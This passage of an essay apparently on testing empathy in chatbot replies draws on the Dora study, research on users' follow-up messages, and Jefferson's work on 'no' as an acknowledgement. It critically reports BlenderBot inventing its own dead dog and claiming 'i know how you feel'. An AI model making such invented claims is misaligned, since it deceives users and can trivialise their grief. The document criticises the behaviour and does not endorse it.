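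The Dora study can't show what caused the change. The developers altered the voice, the speed, the language model and its instructions at the same time, as Hazel and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also chose excerpts to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how often it occurred. Four of the six work for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora.

The excerpts suggest that Dora's wording may also be a cause. Dora asked how the patient was "feeling" in eight of the ten earlier excerpts, but how they were "doing" in all three later excerpts that include the question. After an operation, "feeling" sounds more like a medical question. In the only earlier excerpt where Dora asked how the patient was "doing" and used his name, he answered "i'm okay thank you", the only thanks in the ten earlier excerpts. People also paused for about as long in the later calls as in the earlier ones.

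A friendly answer to "how are you" shows what someone expects of Dora, but not how well Dora would respond to a trouble. The patient with dry eyes had just mentioned a small one, and Dora's next turn would have shown how it responded, but Hazel and colleagues don't include that turn.

### What the user does next

A tester with access to real conversations can apply the same idea to a model's replies by looking at the user's next message.

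| After the reply, the user... | Example | What it may show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborates | "He was fourteen. The house is very quiet." | The reply made it easy to say more | The user may have meant to say it anyway, or the model may have asked |
| Thanks the model | "Thanks, that's kind." | The user noticed the sympathy | A plain "thanks" may be for the steps, or just a polite way to finish |
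| Corrects it | "I'm not upset, I just want to cancel." | The reply was too direct or misread the message | Many users won't bother to correct a machine |
| Repeats the trouble | "Like I said, he died on Tuesday." | The reply missed or brushed past it | The date may matter to the request |
| Leaves | No further message | Very little | The user may have got what they wanted or given up |

A user repeating their trouble is probably the clearest sign of failure, because they have to do extra work to bring it up again. *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication* (Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin, 2023) describes an example from a 2018 chatbot competition. A user tells a bot that they are not well, and it asks what they do for a living. The user explains that they have a fever, and the bot says it is sorry to hear that. When the user adds that they have a cold, the bot repeats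 its sentence word for word, and the user sends three angry faces.

That conversation also shows why length is a poor measure. Concannon and colleagues report that the developers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot, used the number of turns in a conversation as a measure of empathy. By that measure, each complaint from the user with the fever would have raised the bot's score.

A user's thanks are harder to interpret. The son who was trying to fly home to his dying mother thanked the airline agents even though they had turned him down. Silence is harder still, because someone who closes the chat may be cancelling the order, ringing a friend or crying.

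Existing systems for classifying users' next messages don't suit this purpose well. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model classifies messages as positive or negative feedback. Under its instructions, moving on to the next stage is a good sign, and a message that sounds neutral should lean negative. Suppose a chatbot ignores Biscuit's death and the owner asks, "Can I get a refund on the last bag?" The classifier would probably count the chatbot's reply as a success because the owner has moved on. If a reply went well and the owner answered, "He was fourteen," the classifier might count that as negative feedback because it sounds neutral.

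*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) has categories for praise and for four kinds of dissatisfaction, such as rephrasing a request or correcting a mistake. It doesn't count ordinary follow-ups as feedback, so it would miss someone who responds to sympathy by saying more. A tester needs categories like those in the table, and two people to try them out. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a model coded users' next messages and one person checked some of its decisions, so the study couldn't show whether people would agree on the categories.

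A single next message proves little, but a tester can compare many. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) compared how often users wrote something constructive after two kinds of reply, then repeated the comparison among users who had been in a similar state beforehand. A tester could similarly compare how often users elaborate after replies with and without an acknowledgement, separating users who had already written about the trouble at length from those who had mentioned it in a few words.

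Assigning the replies at random would be better still, as Hazel and colleagues suggest for future work on Dora. Half the users who mention a loss could get a one-line acknowledgement and half a longer one. If more of the users who get the longer one write "I just need the steps", it is probably too much. But a reply that gets people to say more isn't necessarily better, because someone who says "thanks" and gets on with their day may have had the reply they needed.

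### Whether a model may say "I understand"

A friend who has lost a dog has to decide whether mentioning it would help, but a model has never had a dog and would have to make one up. Concannon and colleagues gave BlenderBot, a small chatbot from 2020, messages from someone whose twelve-year-old labrador had died. It began well enough with "sorry for your loss". Two replies later it wrote "i know how you feel", claimed to have lost its own dog a few months earlier, and said it had been through so much.

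Concannon and colleagues argue that such a reply is likely to trivialise the person's loss and turns attention to the machine's invented struggles. The messages came from a dataset, so no bereaved owner was there to react, but probably few would have been comforted. A current model is probably more likely to write "I completely understand how you feel" than to invent a dog, and that reply is a harder case.

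One position that follows from the Dora study is that "I understand" succeeds if users treat it as understanding, whatever is happening inside the machine. Concannon and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and others that offers some support. People who disclosed personal matters to what they thought was a chatbot benefited as much as people who knew they were talking to a person. However, a person was writing the chatbot's replies. The experiment therefore shows that believing they were talking to a chatbot didn't reduce the benefit to people, but it doesn't show that a machine could have written those replies.

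The opposing view is that the same words mean less from a machine, which fits the lower ratings people give to replies they believe AI wrote. In a study by Urakami and others, cited by Concannon and colleagues, people disagreed sharply about statements in which a machine expressed feelings. They more readily accepted a machine that showed interest or understood the situation than one that claimed to know what they felt.

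Concannon and colleagues also ask whether a system that feigns empathy is lying, if something without consciousness can lie. The user's next message can't settle this, because a false claim may still comfort them. A developer could reasonably forbid false claims, such as the invented dog, even if users liked them.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the model shows what it has understood without claiming to share the feeling. Concannon and colleagues point to phrases such as "you sound upset" and "you said you felt angry", which tell the other person what the speaker is basing their understanding on. Thell (2022), in *Do I understand you right then?*, studied 56 chats in which Swedish social services counsellors summarised people's problems to check that they had understood them. A model can honestly do the same. Replying "So that's one last delivery due on Friday, and you'd like it stopped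 before then" shows Biscuit's owner that the model has read the message.

A summary is also useful because it can reveal a misunderstanding. When Concannon and colleagues told BlenderBot that someone hadn't received a single birthday present, it asked what kind of gift they got. A user could easily see and correct that mistake, which a reply of "I understand" would have hidden.

Saying "I understand" can also be a way to end talk about a trouble. Stommel and te Molder (2018), in *Empathically designed responses as a gateway to advice in Dutch counseling calls*, note earlier findings that professionals may use displays of empathy this way. A familiar example is "I understand how hard this is. Here are five tips."

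For the criterion of directness, a tester could fail a reply if the model invents an experience or claims to know firsthand how the user feels, and pass it if the model restates the user's situation or offers a hedged guess, such as "that sounds hard". "I understand" by itself is a weak pass, since it could follow any message. "I'm sorry" is acceptable because, although a machine may not feel sorrow, few people read a conventional condolence as a report on the sender's state of mind.

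### One language, different listeners

A criterion that works for written English may not work for everyone who writes it. *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?* (Jefferson, 2002) examines how listeners respond to negative statements such as "I hadn't a cardigan on". They can say "yes", "mm hm" or "no".

Jefferson had long felt that listeners who said "no" were taking the speaker's side. In one of her favourite recordings, Maggie, who has blacked out briefly at a wedding reception, tells a colleague that her mother asked if she'd had too much to drink, and that she said no. The colleague answers with a long, emphatic "No". But Harrie Mazeland suggested that Dutch listeners use "nee" just to show that they are following, so Jefferson went through British and American recordings to check.

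| Listeners | Negative statements with a short response | Responses that were "no" |
|---|---|---|
| British, in everyday talk | 193 | 86% |
| British doctors | 63 | 37% |
| American, in everyday talk | 248 | 27% |
| American doctors | 68 | 0% |

Jefferson concluded that Americans tend to use "no" only to take the speaker's side, while British people also use it to acknowledge what they have heard. A British listener may need to say "no, no" to sound sympathetic. The figures for doctors are less reliable, because the British ones all came from one clinic and most of the American ones came from various kinds of therapy.

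A chat model has little use for this "no", which would look like a refusal on the screen. The finding matters more to testers who base their standards on recordings. An American coding British phone calls could hear sympathy in nearly every "no" and conclude that British listeners are unusually warm. Raters should therefore come from the same country as the users whose messages they read, even when everyone speaks English.

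Counting also hid a pattern that Jefferson found by reading the cases. In one, Alice complains about getting cold while she listened to a bereaved neighbour, and Marian keeps trying to ask the neighbour's age. Marian first responds to a negative statement with "no", but a little later, after more failed attempts to ask, she responds to one with "yes". Jefferson suggests that Marian was becoming less willing to sympathise.

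The evidence from other languages is patchier. The Dutch and Swedish studies come from counselling, where professionals have their own reasons for summarising and sympathising. They show that these practices aren't peculiar to English, but they don't show how much sympathy Dutch or Swedish speakers expect from a chat model when cancelling an order. Customs around condolence differ even more widely, as the women in Jigawa made clear. If a tester translates an English test, speakers of the new language should reset its limits on directness before anyone runs it.

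### Users who want no sympathy from a machine

Some people don't talk to machines the way they talk to people. Hazel and colleagues cite research on Google Home users who addressed the device in a style of their own, and on callers to a Russian local government voice agent whose requests sounded like search queries. Someone who writes to a chatbot this way might type, "cancel repeat order dog food, dog died".

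The tester can write some matched pairs in this style, with "found cheaper brand" in the plain half. For the message about the death, the card could allow the reply to acknowledge it in half a sentence at most. A reply that gives the steps would pass with or without "Sorry about your dog", but one that adds a paragraph about grief would fail.

But some people who send clipped messages may still want sympathy. Dora's earlier patients gave one-word answers to a machine they seemed to expect little from, and later patients said more to a machine that sounded better. Terse users may prefer a plain answer, or they may only have learned that machines don't respond to anything else. A tester can find out by asking them, or by giving some of them the half-sentence of sympathy and seeing whether they ignore it.
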